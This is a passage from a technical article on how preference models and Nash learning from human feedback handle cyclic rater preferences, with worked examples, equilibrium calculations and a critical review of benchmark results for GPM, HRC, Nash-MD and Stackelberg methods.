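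| HRC, two planes | 57.12% | 70.67% |

GPM's large advantage on the original RewardBench almost disappeared. With the smaller base model, GPM was at most half a point ahead of Bradley-Terry, and with the larger one it was slightly behind. HRC had the highest average in both columns, but it beat the next best method by only 1.23 and 0.85 points.

Differences of that size may not mean much. When the researchers removed individual features from HRC on the larger model, such as vector rescaling, the averages ranged from 69.98% to 71.25%, and the highest came from a version without one of the features they recommend.

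They also emphasise HRC's results on Ties, a part of the benchmark in which several answers are equally correct. With the larger model, HRC scored 74.51%, compared with 73.53% for both Bradley-Terry and the better GPM. These percentages correspond to 102 prompts, so HRC led by one prompt. With the smaller model, it also led the better GPM by one prompt.

### The cost of flexibility

A general preference model can do worse than a scalar one when the raters' preferences follow a ranking. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) works through a simple case in which a scalar reward is exactly right and raters judge every pair among K responses the same number of times. A reward model can estimate each response's reward using the judgements of all K − 1 pairs that include it, whereas an unrestricted preference model estimates each pair's win rate only from the judgements of that pair.

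With the same number of judgements, the upper limit on the unrestricted model's error is larger by a factor that grows like √K, where K is the number of responses. That factor doubles if K rises from 25 to 100. These are upper limits, so the actual errors may differ by less.

GPM should fall somewhere between these extremes. It uses the same vector for a response in every comparison, so judgements of one pair also inform its predictions for other pairs. But each additional plane gives the model more freedom to fit noise as if it were a cycle.

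## What does Nash learning from human feedback do when preferences cycle?

A general preference model can predict the winner of every pair in a cycle, but its predictions do not determine which response a policy should produce, because for each response in the cycle, most raters prefer another one. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) treats the choice as a game between two policies and trains towards a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time.

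### The preference game

Two policies, π and π′, receive the same prompt, and each draws a response. Each policy's payoff is the probability that raters prefer its response, as predicted by the preference model. On average, π receives

P(π beats π′) = Σ π(y) · π′(y′) · P(y beats y′)

where the sum runs over every pair of responses. A response ties with itself, so P(y beats y) is 1/2, and the two payoffs always add up to 1.

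A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which changing either one alone would not raise its win rate against the other. In this game, a policy belongs to an equilibrium exactly when its lowest win rate against any opponent is as high as possible, so Munos and colleagues look for a policy with this property.

That lowest win rate is one half. It cannot be higher, because an opponent can copy the policy, and two identical policies each win half the time. It cannot be lower because of John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. Suppose the best win rate a player can guarantee is v. By the theorem, the opponent has a policy that holds the player to v, so the opponent's best guarantee is 1 − v. Both players have the same options, so their best guarantees are equal. Therefore v = 1 − v, and v is one half.

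The guarantee holds on average over raters and over the responses the policy might draw, so a particular response can still lose badly to a particular rival.

### The equilibria of the two cycles

In the even cycle, the equilibrium policy produces each response a third of the time. Against this mixture, A ties with itself, beats B two thirds of the time and beats C one third of the time, so its average win rate is 50%. The same holds for B and C.

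In the uneven cycle, the equilibrium policy produces A and B with probability 1/6 each and C with probability 2/3. Each response again wins exactly half the time against the mixture.

| Response | Against A (1/6) | Against B (1/6) | Against C (2/3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% | 40% | 50% |
| B | 10% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| C | 60% | 40% | 50% | 50% |

When three responses form a cycle, each one's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. A's win rate over B is 40 points above an even split and the other two are 10 points above it, so C is four times as likely as A or B. B is risky to produce because it loses so often to A. Once B is unlikely, A rarely faces the response it beats and more often faces C, which beats it.

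The scalar reward model, by contrast, gave A the highest reward. An opponent that always produced C would beat the policy trained on these rewards about 60% of the time. No opponent can win more than half of its comparisons with the equilibrium policy. Any policy that uses only A, B and C wins exactly half, so the equilibrium policy does not beat the policy trained on scalar rewards.

Koriyama and Liang (2026) object in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* that NLHF trains a policy to face an adversary and is therefore more pessimistic than training on a reward. In the uneven cycle, for example, a policy that always produces A wins 60% of the time against an opponent that produces each response equally often, while the equilibrium policy wins only 50%. A developer who knows roughly which alternatives users will see may reasonably prefer A, but the equilibrium is more useful when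 the competing responses are unknown or likely to change.

The equilibrium policy doesn't randomise if one response beats all the others, even if the others form a cycle. For example, if A, B and C form a cycle and D beats each of them only 51% of the time, the policy always produces D.

### Different answers for different users

When there is no such winner, the equilibrium policy must randomise. Two people who ask it the same question get different responses half the time in the uneven cycle and two thirds of the time in the even one. Pásztor and colleagues argue that this is undesirable where consistency and reliability matter.

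Language models normally sample their responses, so users already see some variation, but A, B and C differ in more than wording. One user would get a short, correct explanation of compound interest and another would get a well-written one with several mistakes. For a question about medication, a developer might accept a policy that loses 60% of comparisons with some rival so that everyone gets the same answer. When users ask for a poem suggestion, variety could be an advantage.

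### Training towards the equilibrium

Munos and colleagues first train a preference model on comparisons and then train the policy against it. As in standard RLHF, they add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, π_ref, partly because the preference model is likely to be most accurate on the kind of responses that policy produces. Both players pay the penalty:

P_τ(π beats π′) = P(π beats π′) − τ · KL(π, π_ref) + τ · KL(π′, π_ref)

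Here τ sets the strength of the penalty, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two policies. Munos and colleagues prove that the game with the penalty has exactly one equilibrium. Its policy satisfies

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(P(y beats π*) / τ) / Z

This has the same form as the best policy under a scalar reward, but with the response's win rate against the policy itself in place of the reward. A response's value therefore depends on what else the policy produces.

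The penalty changes the solution. If the three responses in the uneven cycle start out equally likely and τ is 0.1, the equilibrium policy produces A 39% of the time, B 13% and C 48%. An opponent that always produced C would beat this policy about 53% of the time, so the original guarantee no longer holds exactly.

Finding the equilibrium is harder than maximising a fixed reward, because training can follow the preference cycle. If the policy mostly produces A, then C has the highest win rate and training moves towards C. B then has the highest win rate, and after that A does again. With many standard methods, only the average of all past policies approaches the equilibrium, while the current policy may keep cycling. Using that average would mean storing many copies of a large language model.

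Munos and colleagues designed an algorithm, Nash-MD, whose current policy converges. The letters MD stand for mirror descent, a standard way to update probabilities gradually. Each update has two steps. The first blends the current policy with the starting policy:

π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ)

The second raises the probability of responses that do well against the blend:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_mix(y) · exp(η · P(y beats π_mix))

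The learning rate η sets the size of the update, and ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The policy plays against the blend rather than against its latest version, so each update pulls it back towards a fixed point, which damps the circling.

In the uneven cycle, if the three responses start out equally likely, A wins 60% of comparisons with the starting policy, C wins 50% and B wins 40%. The first update therefore shifts probability towards A, as training on a scalar reward would. As A becomes more common, C's win rate rises and the probabilities shift towards C. Koriyama and Liang prove a similar result for a related procedure. If the cyclic part of the preferences is small relative to the strength of the penalty, the first round approximately matches training on a scalar reward, and the main effect of the cycle appears in the second. With a weak penalty, even a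 slight cycle can matter.

For Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues prove that after T updates with a suitable, decreasing learning rate,

KL(π*, π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T + 1))

The distance to the equilibrium with the penalty shrinks at least as fast as 1/T, where T is the number of updates. With τ = 0.1, the bound on this distance falls below 0.01 only after about 80,000 updates, although actual convergence may be faster. The proof also assumes that the policy has a separate, adjustable probability for every response and that the win rates are known exactly, neither of which holds for a language model.

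In the version for language models, the policy and its opponent each generate a response, and the preference model's prediction is the reward. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how much of the starting policy is mixed into the opponent. The policy plays against itself at 0 and against the starting policy at 1, where it learns to beat one fixed opponent and training no longer aims for the equilibrium.

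Munos and colleagues also expect NLHF to depend less on which pairs raters compare than a reward model does. This is true if the preference model has enough data to learn every win rate. But if nobody compares A with B in the uneven cycle, the preference model has to predict that win rate without data on the pair. If it predicts that B usually beats A, then B appears to beat both other responses and the equilibrium policy always produces B. A scalar model trained on the same data also ranks B first.

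### Maximal lotteries and the von Neumann winner

Voting theorists studied the same solution long before anyone applied it to language models. They call it a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over candidates that does at least as well as any other distribution in pairwise majority contests. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) credits the idea to Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984. Halpern and colleagues point out that NLHF without the penalty produces exactly this lottery for each prompt. For a short list of responses, linear programming can find it without self-play.

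Researchers who study dueling bandits call the same distribution a von Neumann winner. In a dueling bandit problem, a learner picks two options at a time and sees only which one wins. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang, Liu and Jin with the first game formulation for language models, earlier that year. Munos and colleagues then added the penalty.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the connection to argue for equilibrium policies. It cites a 2020 result by Brandl and Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic voting rule to satisfy Kenneth Arrow's axioms. No ordinary, non-dictatorial voting rule can satisfy those axioms with three or more candidates. The researchers also trained a language model on cyclic preferences among three colours, and it learned to name each colour about 33% of the time.

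Halpern and colleagues give another argument, based on raters' average satisfaction. Comparisons show which response a rater prefers but give only limited information about how much she prefers it, so any rule can pick a response that pleases a majority slightly and disappoints a minority greatly. Distortion measures this loss as the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average under the chosen policy. If raters' choices follow their own rewards with decisiveness η, the equilibrium policy's distortion is at most about η/2 when η is large. Apart from smaller terms, no rule that uses only anonymous comparisons has a better worst case.

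The result also holds with the penalty if the comparison is limited to policies that stay equally close to the starting policy. However, the result assumes each rater's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model, so it covers cycles that arise from pooling raters but not cycles within one person's preferences.

### Should C come before A?

In the uneven cycle, A wins 65% of its comparisons with the other two responses and C wins 50%, yet the equilibrium policy produces C four times as often as A. A developer who used the Borda voting rule, which counts total wins, would choose A. Halpern and colleagues note that this rule favours responses that are acceptable in many comparisons, which is a reasonable aim.

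But the number of wins depends on which other responses are in the comparison. Suppose the policy had generated five near-identical versions of A instead of one, and raters were indifferent among them. Each version of A would win 55% of its comparisons, while C would win about 57%, because it would face A five times. C would rank first, even though the raters' preferences had not changed. In the equilibrium, the five versions would share A's probability of 1/6, and B and C would keep theirs. This is a practical advantage of the equilibrium, since language models often produce near-copies.

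A more serious objection is that the equilibrium does not determine which attribute should count. In the compound interest example, C is the clearest response but has the most mistakes. If raters' preferences among those responses formed the uneven cycle, the equilibrium policy would produce C two thirds of the time only because A beats B by a wide margin, even if nobody had decided that clarity matters more than accuracy.

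No calculation from the win rates can correct this, because the win rates don't include the raters' reasons. A developer who thinks accuracy should come first has to make that priority part of the raters' instructions or the training objective. If accuracy decided every comparison, A would beat both other responses and the equilibrium policy would always produce A.

### Self-play variants

Several later methods also have the policy play against its own responses but change how it learns from the results. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) summarise three of them in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*.

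- Self-play preference optimization (SPO) uses a single learner. The reward for a response is its win rate against other responses from the current policy, and reinforcement learning does the rest.
- SPPO, a separate method with the same full name, estimates these win rates from samples and updates the policy's probabilities to match them.
- Iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO) avoids estimating a win rate for each response. It trains directly on preferred and rejected pairs with a squared loss, much as IPO does, and then collects new pairs from the updated policy.

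INPO can deal with cycles even though its loss, like DPO's, compares one number per response. Each round has a new opponent, so the numbers can change. A can have a higher number than C in one round and a lower one in the next. DPO fits one set of numbers to all the data, so it cannot adjust them this way.

### Convergence without the penalty

The penalty makes an equilibrium easier to find but also shifts that equilibrium, as the 53% win rate for C showed. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies how to reach the original equilibrium using an existing algorithm, optimistic multiplicative weights update (OMWU). OMWU takes a provisional step based on the last win rates, recalculates the win rates against that provisional policy, and uses the new rates to make the actual update.

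The duality gap measures progress. It is twice the amount by which the best opponent's win rate exceeds 50%, so a gap of 0.02 means that no opponent wins more than 51% of the time. Ignoring smaller factors, halving the gap with SPPO requires about four times as many total steps, and SPPO's guarantee covers only the average of its policies. With EGPO, a later method, halving the gap requires about twice as many total steps. With OMWU, after an initial period, each halving adds only a fixed number of steps, and the guarantee covers the current policy.

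In one demonstration, response A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. The policy starts by producing one of these responses almost every time. It first moves round the cycle and then settles quickly towards the equilibrium.

The proof requires an equilibrium that gives every response some probability. Both worked examples meet this condition, but it fails if even one response loses to all the others. A language model can produce many responses that no rater would choose, so the condition seems unrealistic for the full set. The guaranteed speed also falls with the cube of the smallest equilibrium probability, which would be tiny if thousands of responses shared the total probability.

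### Finding the response that would win

Most convergence proofs assume that the win rates are known. In practice, a developer has to pay for comparisons, and the current policy usually determines which responses raters see. If the policy almost always produces A, it may never produce C, and the comparisons then won't show that C beats A.

Nan and colleagues prove that this can be a severe problem for INPO by constructing a case in which the number of samples it needs grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. With a penalty strength of 0.01, their bound implies that even 900 million samples would leave the policy far from equilibrium with 95% probability. This is a worst case built for the proof, so it does not mean that INPO usually needs so many samples.

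Their alternative, exploratory Nash preference optimization (ENPO), trains a second policy, the explorer, to look for opponents that reveal gaps in the learner's knowledge. Each new comparison pairs a response from the explorer with one from an earlier version of the learner. An extra term in the loss keeps the exploration from destabilising training. They prove that ENPO avoids the exponential growth, though the proof assumes a finite set of possible policies. Their version for language models uses a simpler substitute for the explorer.

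### Answering one response with another

Pásztor and colleagues replace the simultaneous game with one in which the players take turns. In Stackelberg learning from human feedback, a Leader produces a response, then a Follower sees it and tries to produce a better one. The Leader learns to choose responses that are hard to improve on.

In both worked examples, the best Follower replies to A with C, to B with A and to C with B. In the even cycle, every response then loses equally often, so the Leader does equally well with any of them. In the uneven cycle, B would win only 10% of the time against the Follower's reply, while A and C would each win 40%, so the Leader can always produce A or always produce C. Without the penalty, the Leader never needs to randomise, because the Follower sees the actual response before replying.

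One language model can play both Leader and Follower. As the Follower, it receives the first response and an instruction to improve it, so a user who dislikes the first response can ask for another. Suppose the raters form the even cycle and a user likes A best. If the equilibrium policy draws responses independently, the chance that she has seen A is 56% after two draws and 70% after three. With the Leader and Follower, the chance is 67% after two responses and 100% after three, when she has seen all three responses.

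This advantage comes from not repeating a response, so an equilibrium policy that avoided its earlier answers would do equally well in the example. The Follower may have a larger advantage when there are too many responses to try them all, because it has learned which changes most raters prefer, but it has not learned this particular user's preferences. Pásztor and colleagues also acknowledge that their algorithm's convergence guarantee covers the average of its policies, not the final one.

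Koriyama and Liang take the idea of repeated improvement further. Their method replaces a response x with a response y with a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp(U(x, y))

where U(x, y) is larger the more raters prefer y to x. Repeating this step produces a Markov chain, a random process in which each response depends only on the one before. The aligned policy is the distribution that the chain settles into.

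These methods give different answers for the uneven cycle. In the table, the three responses start out equally likely, and U is the log-odds of y beating x.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward, penalty 0.1 | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| Nash equilibrium, no penalty | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| Nash equilibrium, penalty 0.1 | 39% | 13% | 48% |
| Markov chain | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Stackelberg Leader, no penalty | Always A or always C | Never | Always A or always C |

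All of them except the scalar reward represent the win rates correctly, so a correct preference model does not by itself determine the policy. The developer also has to choose how to handle the cycle.

### Theoretical limits of equilibrium policies

The equilibrium also depends on how a developer turns win rates into payoffs. The probabilities of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 for the uneven cycle come from using the probability of winning as the payoff. If the payoff is the log-odds of winning instead, the policy produces C about 73% of the time. If only the majority winner counts, whatever the margin, it produces each response one third of the time.

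Suppose a fourth response, E, loses to A, B and C. All three choices above give E no probability. A, B and C form the Smith set, the smallest group of responses that each beat everything outside the group. A method is Smith consistent if it produces only responses from this set. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) gives the exact conditions on the payoffs for Smith consistency, and a broad range of payoffs satisfies them.

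One requirement is a form of antisymmetry: A's advantage over B must always equal B's disadvantage against A. According to the paper, several preference models in current use do not guarantee this. For example, a pairwise model with position bias might predict that A beats B 70% of the time in one order and that B beats A 50% of the time in the other. GPM's scores satisfy the requirement by construction.

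The same paper proves that equilibrium policies cannot in general achieve preference matching, in which the policy's probabilities reflect the division of opinion among raters. If there are only two responses, A and B, and 60% of raters prefer A, a matching policy would produce A 60% of the time, but the equilibrium policy always produces A. The proof rules out exact matching for any smooth way of turning win rates into payoffs.

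A penalty makes the policy less extreme, but its proportions still don't generally match the raters' preferences. If the two responses start out equally likely and τ is 0.25, the policy produces A about 60% of the time when 60% of raters prefer it, but only 83% of the time when 90% do. The paper suggests studying other forms of penalty, since earlier work achieved matching in RLHF by changing that term.

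This limits the claim by Munos and colleagues that the equilibrium better reflects the diversity of preferences. If the three groups of raters in their example make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the total, the equilibrium probabilities match those shares, but this close match is specific to the example. With 40% accuracy raters, 35% completeness raters and 25% clarity raters, the equilibrium policy produces their favourites, A, B and C, 50%, 20% and 30% of the time, so the smallest group's favourite appears more often than the second-largest group's.

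In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) object more broadly to averaging, because two policies can have the same average win rate even if one of them fails badly for certain prompts or raters. An exact equilibrium policy wins at least half the time on each prompt, so failures on particular prompts would come from imperfect training. But even an exact equilibrium policy can fail particular raters, such as the 40% who prefer B in the example with two responses.

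Horwitz and colleagues replace the average payoff with a risk measure, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes. They prove that, with a suitable measure and a penalty, the game still has a unique equilibrium that one policy can reach by playing against itself. The developer must decide which bad outcomes matter and how much weight to give them.

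## Do methods that allow for cycles train better language models?

Policies trained with these methods often score somewhat higher on benchmarks than policies trained on a scalar reward. But the margins are small, and the experiments give little reason to think that cycles explain them.

### Nash learning on summaries

Munos and colleagues tested Nash learning on summarisation, with models that are small by current standards. They trained a preference model and a scalar reward model of equal size on 92,820 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They trained policies against each model for 10,000 steps. A much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, judged 2,000 comparisons between each pair of policies.

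The Nash-MD policies differed in how much of the starting policy the researchers mixed into the opponent.

| Share of the starting policy in the opponent | Win rate against the scalar-reward policy |
|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 14.8% |

With a share of 0.125, Nash-MD also beat self-play 59% of the time and won at least 53% of its comparisons with each of the 13 other policies. Training against a fixed opponent, the starting policy, worked badly. The resulting policy beat that opponent less often (94%) than the scalar-reward policy did (99%), even though it was trained only to do so. Munos and colleagues suspect that the policy trained this way had overfit the preference model.

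Each win rate has a margin of error of about 2.3 points, which is too small to explain the drop from 59.8% to 51.9% and the rise back to 56.1%. There is no obvious reason for a share of 0.25 to do worse than the shares on either side of it, so luck in training may have contributed. If so, the best of several settings will look better than it is.

Munos and colleagues say they did not set out to show that one approach is superior, and that a fair comparison is difficult because one approach relies on a learned preference model and the other on a learned reward model. Their preference model reached about 78% accuracy on held-out human judgements, compared with 76% for the reward model. This higher accuracy could have produced a better policy even if the human preferences contained no cycles.

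The result also depended on the judge. Self-play beat the scalar-reward policy by 74% to 26% when scored by the training objective, which combines the small preference model's verdicts with the penalty, but the two were about level when PaLM 2 Large judged them.

PaLM 2's verdicts contain a cycle between policies. The policy trained with Nash-EMA, a related method, beat the scalar-reward policy, which beat the self-play policy, which beat the Nash-EMA policy. All three win rates were about 51%, so sampling error alone could explain the cycle.

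### GPM and longer responses

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds with either GPM or a Bradley-Terry reward model, each built from a language model with 2 or 8 billion parameters. They used SPPO, the self-play method that rewards a response for its average win rate, and their own variant, GPO, which uses the average log-odds of winning instead.

They tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge comparing each response with one from GPT-4-Turbo. AI judges tend to favour longer responses, so the benchmark gives both a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which estimates how often the policy would win if its responses were as long as its opponent's. The results after the third round were as follows.

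| Preference model size and method | Raw, Bradley-Terry | Raw, GPM | Length-controlled, Bradley-Terry | Length-controlled, GPM | Extra length with GPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.12% | 45.61% | 40.01% | 36.06% | 17% |
| 2B, GPO | 44.20% | 48.25% | 42.21% | 37.74% | 20% |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.92% | 41.64% | 42.55% | 39.45% | 22% |
| 8B, GPO | 38.56% | 41.54% | 40.37% | 38.98% | 65% |

Across all three rounds, GPM had the higher raw win rate in all 12 comparisons but the higher length-controlled win rate in only two, both after the first round. The two measures give different results because the GPM policies wrote longer responses, which win more often with this judge. Length control removes the part of the win rate that length predicts.

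Length control can penalise a longer response too much if it is also the better one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPM may favour comprehensive answers that are helpful, detailed and well written. That may be true of some responses, but the results for the 8B model with GPO are evidence against it as a general defence of longer responses. Between the second and third rounds, the policy's responses became 54% longer, but its raw win rate fell from 42.80% to 41.54%. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 marks out of ten, fell from 8.13 to 7.54, below the untrained policy's 8.03.

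They also tried adjusting GPO's loss for response length. After one round, the length-controlled rates were 45.55% with GPM and 45.51% with Bradley-Terry, a difference of 0.04 percentage points. Compared with ordinary GPO, the responses were no shorter, and both rates were lower with the same judge.

Scores from different studies are hard to compare because they depend heavily on the judge. The Bradley-Terry policy in the first row has a length-controlled win rate of 40.01% with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and 66.81% with GPT-4o-mini.

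### The hybrid model and its training schedule

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* reports better results for HRC, which adds a scalar reward to GPM. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds on prompts from UltraFeedback, sampling five responses to each prompt. They used SPPO with all three kinds of preference model, and for HRC they also used a variant called dynamic SPPO (DSPPO), which changes the weights of HRC's two parts between rounds.

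The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o-mini as judge, and win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. The researchers built the preference models from Gemma-2B-it ("Gemma") and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ("Llama").

| Method | AlpacaEval, Gemma | AlpacaEval, Llama | Arena-Hard, Gemma | Arena-Hard, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, SPPO | 40.08% | 40.56% | 40.9% | 43.7% |
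| GPM, SPPO | 40.25% | 41.14% | 42.1% | 41.2% |
| HRC, SPPO | 43.00% | 40.62% | 43.6% | 44.6% |
| HRC, DSPPO | 44.75% | 41.90% | 46.8% | 44.7% |

The headline figures, 44.75% and 46.8%, both come from the Gemma preference model. On AlpacaEval, the win rate is 4.67 points higher than with Bradley-Terry. Replacing Bradley-Terry with HRC adds 2.92 points, and the schedule adds the other 1.75. With the Llama preference model, the same two changes add 0.06 and 1.28 points. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 45% has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, and most of these differences are too small to be sure of.

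The Llama preference models predicted preferences on RewardBench 2 much better than the Gemma ones, but the policies trained with the Gemma models got the best AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores. A higher policy score is therefore not good evidence that the preference model represented people's preferences more accurately.

The schedule makes it possible to examine the cyclic term separately. In round t, DSPPO multiplies the scalar reward by 1 + λ/√t and the cyclic term by 1 − λ/√t. The main results use λ = 1, so the first round doubles the scalar reward and omits the cyclic term. By the third round, the cyclic term has only 42% of its normal weight.

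After that first round, the Gemma-based DSPPO policy scored 40.33% on AlpacaEval, compared with 37.35% for Bradley-Terry and 39.72% for the complete HRC model. On Arena-Hard, it scored 36.7%, compared with 32.9% for Bradley-Terry and 39.3% for the complete HRC model. So HRC's scalar reward beat the Bradley-Terry reward by 3 to 4 points without the cyclic term. With the Llama preference model, it was 1 point ahead on AlpacaEval and slightly behind on Arena-Hard.

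The Gemma result has at least two possible explanations. HRC learns its scalar reward together with the cyclic term, which may leave the reward less distorted by cycles in the data. Alternatively, doubling any scalar reward might have helped, since it makes each update larger. A Bradley-Terry policy trained on the same schedule would help distinguish between these explanations, but the published comparisons do not include one.

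The researchers also varied λ, using the Llama preference model. The weights below are for rounds one, two and three.

| λ | Weight of scalar reward | Weight of cyclic term | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1, −0.41, −0.15 | 3, 2.41, 2.15 | 37.27% |
| −1 | 0, 0.29, 0.42 | 2, 1.71, 1.58 | 38.66% |
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 40.62% |
| 1 | 2, 1.71, 1.58 | 0, 0.29, 0.42 | 41.90% |
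| 2 | 3, 2.41, 2.15 | −1, −0.41, −0.15 | 40.15% |

They conclude that training should start with the ranking and bring in the cyclic term later. But the extreme settings suggest that the cyclic term hardly matters for this benchmark. When λ is 2, the cyclic term's weight is negative in every round, so training pushes the policy against whatever cycles the model has learned. Even so, the score is only half a point lower than when both parts are used normally.

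When λ is −2, the scalar reward has a negative weight, yet the policy still improves on the untrained model's 33.13%. A purely cyclic signal would be unlikely to produce this improvement, so the result is further evidence that the "cyclic" term also ranks responses.

They also trained a larger policy, Gemma-2-9B-it, using the preference models built from Gemma-2B-it. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 38.38% to 48.79% with Bradley-Terry and SPPO, and to 52.20% with HRC and DSPPO. This gain is larger than the one the 8-billion-parameter policy achieved with the Llama preference model. But the comparison changes both the preference model and the schedule, so it doesn't show which of them helped.

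### Stackelberg learning

Pásztor and colleagues compared their Leader and Follower with Nash-MD and with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method they used to represent standard RLHF. They started from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and estimated preferences from HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings on five attributes.

The Leader and Nash-MD performed about equally well. The Leader beat RLOO 61.3% of the time and Nash-MD 50.3% of the time, while Nash-MD beat RLOO 60.7% of the time. The Follower did better, beating RLOO 65.6% of the time, Nash-MD 59.4% and the Leader's own responses 60.5%. However, the judge was the preference model that the researchers had estimated for training, so people or an independent judge might not agree.

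The Follower also has the advantage of seeing a first draft. When the RLOO policy tried to improve its own responses, the new versions won only 40% of the time, so the Follower's training clearly taught it to revise. Revising is useful whether or not preferences are cyclic, and a policy could also learn it from a scalar reward. A fairer test of the game would compare the Follower with a policy trained to revise using a scalar reward.

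A larger experiment started from an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model and used a 70-billion-parameter AI judge for feedback. It compared the resulting model with a released version of Tulu 3 that its developers had trained with DPO from the same starting model. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions when a program can check compliance.

| Model | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | IFEval |
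|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.83% | 14.26% | 67.46% |
| DPO | 33.37% | 40.15% | 75.23% |
| Leader | 35.04% | 25.59% | 71.71% |
| Follower | 44.57% | 34.47% | 61.92% |

Pásztor and colleagues' claim that their method achieves substantially higher AlpacaEval win rates than DPO holds only for length-controlled win rates, and mainly for the Follower. By raw win rate, DPO beats both the Leader and the Follower, the opposite of the pattern with GPM. The Follower was also worse than the starting model at following checkable instructions. DPO learned from different data, including responses from frontier models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the game.

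### What else could raise the scores?

Self-play with fresh samples helps even when the preference model cannot represent a cycle. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, SPPO with the 2B Bradley-Terry model raised the length-controlled win rate from 23.07% to 40.01%, and none of that gain can come from modelling cycles. The comparisons of GPM and HRC with Bradley-Terry control for the effect of self-play by using SPPO with every preference model, but the comparison of Nash-MD with RLHF changes both the training method and the model of preferences.

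SPPO also makes little use of cycles within a single round. It uses only each response's average win rate against the whole sample, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to GPM's predictions for that sample would reproduce those averages exactly. The policy would therefore get the same update from either model.

A cycle affects training only between rounds, when the policy produces a new mix of responses and the averages change. With three rounds, this happens only twice. In the actual experiments, the scalar model learned its rewards in advance from other responses, so its averages did differ from GPM's. But that difference depends on how well each model generalises to new responses, which is separate from whether it can represent a cycle.

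The HRC model in these experiments gives each response five numbers, compared with one in the Bradley-Terry model. This greater capacity could improve that generalisation even if there are no cycles.

The benchmarks are also a poor match for what Nash learning is designed to achieve. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare every policy with one fixed opponent, and when preferences are cyclic, a policy that specialises in beating that opponent can outscore the equilibrium policy. A tournament between many policies, like the one Munos and colleagues ran, is a better test.

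Finally, the judges are language models, which are least consistent when responses are close in quality. In the HRC paper, GPT-4o-mini agreed with one human annotator on 442 of 500 pairs (88%). When one comparison was repeated with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, all three judges ranked HRC with DSPPO first, GPM second and Bradley-Terry third, but the gap between first and third ranged from 0.9 to 3.1 points. These checks make it less likely that the ranking depends on one judge, although related models may share biases. They don't show whether the gains came from prompts with cyclic preferences.

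### An experiment that would isolate the effect

A better experiment would change only whether the preference model can represent cycles, and would report the results separately for prompts where cycles occur. It could work as follows:

1. Sample several responses to each test prompt, and have the same raters judge every pair at least twice. Sort the prompts into those with a reproducible cycle, those with a stable ranking and those that are too close to call.
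2. Train two preference models on the same comparisons, using networks of the same size. Both compute several numbers for each response, but one uses GPM's formula and the other combines the numbers into a single reward.
3. Train a policy against each model with the same optimiser, penalty, number of samples and number of rounds. Repeat the training several times to measure the effect of luck.
4. Compare both policies with every response in the cycle, not just one opponent, using raters who did not supply the training data.

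If representing cycles helps, the first policy should do better on the prompts with reproducible cycles, and its lowest win rate against the responses in a cycle should rise. The policy should have little or no advantage on the prompts with a stable ranking. If it gains equally on both kinds of prompt, the cause is probably capacity or easier training.

The effect would probably be too small to detect in an overall average. Suppose a tenth of prompts have a reproducible cycle and the first policy's win rate is 10 points higher on those. Its overall win rate would rise by only one point, which is less than the standard error on AlpacaEval. For a 10-point difference to be twice its standard error, the researchers would need about 200 prompts with cycles, so they would have to screen about 2,000.

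An easier check could use the existing HRC models. It would compare a policy trained on the complete HRC score with one trained with the cyclic term set to zero in every round, keeping the scalar reward at its normal weight in both. The HRC tests of λ come close to this, but they always change both weights at once.

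## Should a cycle in the labels be kept, resolved or removed?

A developer who finds a cycle in preference data can keep the labels, delete them or try to get better ones. If cyclic preferences are always irrational, a cycle must contain a mistake, and the developer has a good reason to correct or delete the labels.

### The money pump

The best-known argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is that someone with them will pay to end up where she started. *Money-Pump Arguments* illustrates this with a story about a dean who offers a new professor three contracts.

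| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

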